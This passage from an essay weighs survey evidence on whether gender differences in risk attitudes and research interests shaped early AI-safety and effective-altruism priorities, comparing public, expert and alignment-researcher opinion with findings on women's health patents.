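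On the same question, 27% of men and 17% of women named asteroids, a hazard that existential-risk researchers also study. The difference was statistically significant. Men may think more readily of rare, spectacular disasters, although men and women named pandemics and climate change about equally often.

Lack of experience with AI does not fully explain women's scepticism. According to Pew Research Center, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot in 2024, but by 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women had used one. Women were still more pessimistic. However, men are more likely to use chatbots daily and to have heard a lot about AI.

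A study of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada found that differences in willingness to take risks, and in exposure to AI's effects, helped to explain why women were more sceptical of AI than men. The researchers included Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at Caltech, and his former colleague Beatrice Magistro, according to Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk*. Newswav's *Women are more sceptical of AI than men* describes the test of risk-taking as a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Women more often took the certain money, and women who were willing to gamble were about as sceptical of AI as men were.

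The team also varied how likely AI was to create more jobs than it destroyed. When net job gains were certain, men and women supported AI about equally. As they became less likely, women's support fell faster than men's, according to PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*.

This caution gives women more reason to worry about AI, but it may also make them less willing to devote a career to a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that EA members who supported long shots, and who said they were neutral about risk, tended to give AI a higher priority. Women could therefore be more worried about AI than men and still be less attracted to the early institutes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

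### Whether women worry more about bias

The critics' argument depends on women being more alert than men to particular harms, above all discrimination. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) lists many AI risks and gives the share of women among the people who named each one. Some of these figures appear below.

| Risk | People who named it | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erosion of creativity | 1,496 | 57% |
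| Mental health | 490 | 57% |
| Terrorism | 965 | 56% |
| Job losses | 1,864 | 54% |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 51% |
| Disinformation | 1,402 | 50% |
| Climate impact | 426 | 48% |
| Bias | 676 | 46% |

Women made up a smaller share of the people who named bias than of those who named any other risk on the full list. If about half the respondents were women, as in the general population, women were no more likely than men to name bias, and may have been slightly less likely, since the margin of error for their share runs from 42% to 50%. The category probably covers political and racial bias as well as sexism, so men thinking of other kinds of bias could have outnumbered women worried about sexism.

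This counts against the idea that people notice the harms they are most likely to suffer. It counts less against standpoint theory, whose proponents don't expect women to notice sexism automatically. The women who led research on biased software were specialists, many of whom had spent years on the subject, so a random sample of women can't show what such specialists would have contributed to an early institute.

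Travis M. asked people about 16 AI concerns, including discrimination and superintelligence, and found that those who worried more about one tended to worry more about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Being a woman predicted slightly more concern overall, but all the demographic factors together explained only 8% of the variation between people. If researchers resemble this sample, one who takes extinction seriously is more likely than average to take discrimination seriously too, but may still choose to study only one of them.

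### The gap among AI experts

The gender gap is wider among people who work on AI than among the public. In an April 2025 report, Pew Research Center found that 63% of male AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of female experts. Among the public, the figures were 22% of men and 12% of women. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because technical knowledge evidently did not bring men and women to the same view.

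Men and women in AI do different work, though. Tint's count showed that women are more common in research on fairness than in most other branches of language processing, and people who study harms have more reason to be pessimistic. Some of the 27 points may therefore reflect what the experts worked on. The critics would still have a case, because a field that recruited more of these women would have brought in more pessimists. But gender would then have affected the experts' choice of subject more than their reading of the evidence.

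The question was also too general to show which harms the experts had in mind. A woman who expected AI to be bad for the country might have been thinking of lost jobs, discrimination or extinction. Optimism among male experts makes the founders of existential-risk research look even less typical of men in computing.

### Priorities within effective altruism

The 2024 EA Survey offers more direct evidence from inside the communities. About 1,850 people rated different causes. An analysis by Julie Pedersen and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, as summarised by Ballan, found that women and non-binary people gave somewhat higher priority than men to climate change, mental health and global poverty. It found no comparable gender difference in the priority given to AI risk.

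The survey asked respondents to divide EA's resources between types of cause. Men allocated only marginally more to longtermist causes, which include existential risk, than other respondents did. The difference by engagement with EA was much larger, with highly engaged members allocating 38.9% to longtermist causes and less engaged members 29.7%.

A gap like that would have little effect on the movement's average opinion. For example, if women allocated five percentage points less to longtermist causes than men did, raising the share of women in EA from 26% to 50% would lower the average allocation by only 1.2 points.

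But adjusting for engagement may hide part of the difference. A woman who cares mainly about poverty might find that the leaders of her local group prefer to talk about AI, and gradually lose interest. The survey would count her as less engaged, and the adjustment would attribute her priorities to low engagement instead of gender. Someone who left altogether wouldn't appear in the survey. The survey is therefore good evidence that men and women who stay in EA have similar priorities, but much weaker evidence about the women who might have joined a different movement.

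The opinions of people in the effective altruism (EA) movement may not decide what researchers study. EA respondents to AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that other members would put AI risk first. AE Studio noted that funding matched this prediction better than it matched members' actual views. More women could have shifted the movement's opinions without changing the research its largest donors paid for.

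### Opinions within alignment research

Men and women differed more clearly in AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers. The women were more likely to want the field to draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or engineering. They were also slightly less inclined to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it.

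These findings depend on the answers of only 12 or 13 women. If answers on the survey's five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is typical for such questions, the gap between the men's and women's averages would have a margin of error of more than 0.6 points. One woman switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would move the women's average by about 0.3 points. AE Studio described the survey as exploratory and asked so many questions that a few gender differences would probably have appeared by chance.

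The result on control has some outside support. MATS replied that among its own applicants, a much larger group, cooperative AI attracted relatively more women. But more than 55% of all the alignment researchers wanted a more multidisciplinary field, so most of the men probably agreed with the women about that.

Even if all three differences are real, they are not the ones that would best support the critics' argument. A researcher who prefers coexistence to control is still working on how people can live safely with very capable AI, and may have no interest in biased hiring software. Recruiting more women might have brought in more psychologists and social scientists, who might have raised other harms. That effect is plausible but indirect, and an institute could also have achieved it by hiring men from those fields.

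### Lessons from medical invention

The evidence that gender can affect what people work on is clearer in medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, analyzed the text of American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference persisted over decades and across research areas, so it doesn't just reflect women's choice of specialty.

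A difference of 35% is large enough to matter across hundreds of thousands of patents, but it would add few papers in a small field. Suppose that 10% of men's papers and 13.5% of women's papers deal with a certain harm. In a field that is 17% women, 10.6 of every 100 papers would be about that harm, compared with 11.8 at parity. Parity would add about one paper in 100, and men would still write many of the papers on the subject.

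Averages can understate the value of the first few papers on a harm, though. When nobody is studying it, one determined researcher can make it a research subject, much as Citron did for online sexual abuse. An institute with three researchers could have changed a great deal by hiring one different person. But a woman hired there could also have wanted, like Katja Grace, to forecast the arrival of advanced AI.

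The comparison with medicine works best for harms that fall mainly on women. Inventors may know about a health problem because they or their friends have had it. Women are similarly more likely to know someone targeted with a fake sexual image, but nobody knows about extinction in this way. The patents therefore support the view that more women in the field would have led to more work on sexual deepfakes, but give little reason to think that women would have estimated the risk of extinction differently.

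Inventors also often have more freedom than a junior researcher at an institute with a fixed mission. A woman who joined GovAI in 2018, for example, would have had limited room to study image-based abuse. The best test would compare men and women with similar training who could choose their own projects within the same programme. If the men and women chose to study different harms, that would support the critics much more strongly than any difference in how worried they say they are.
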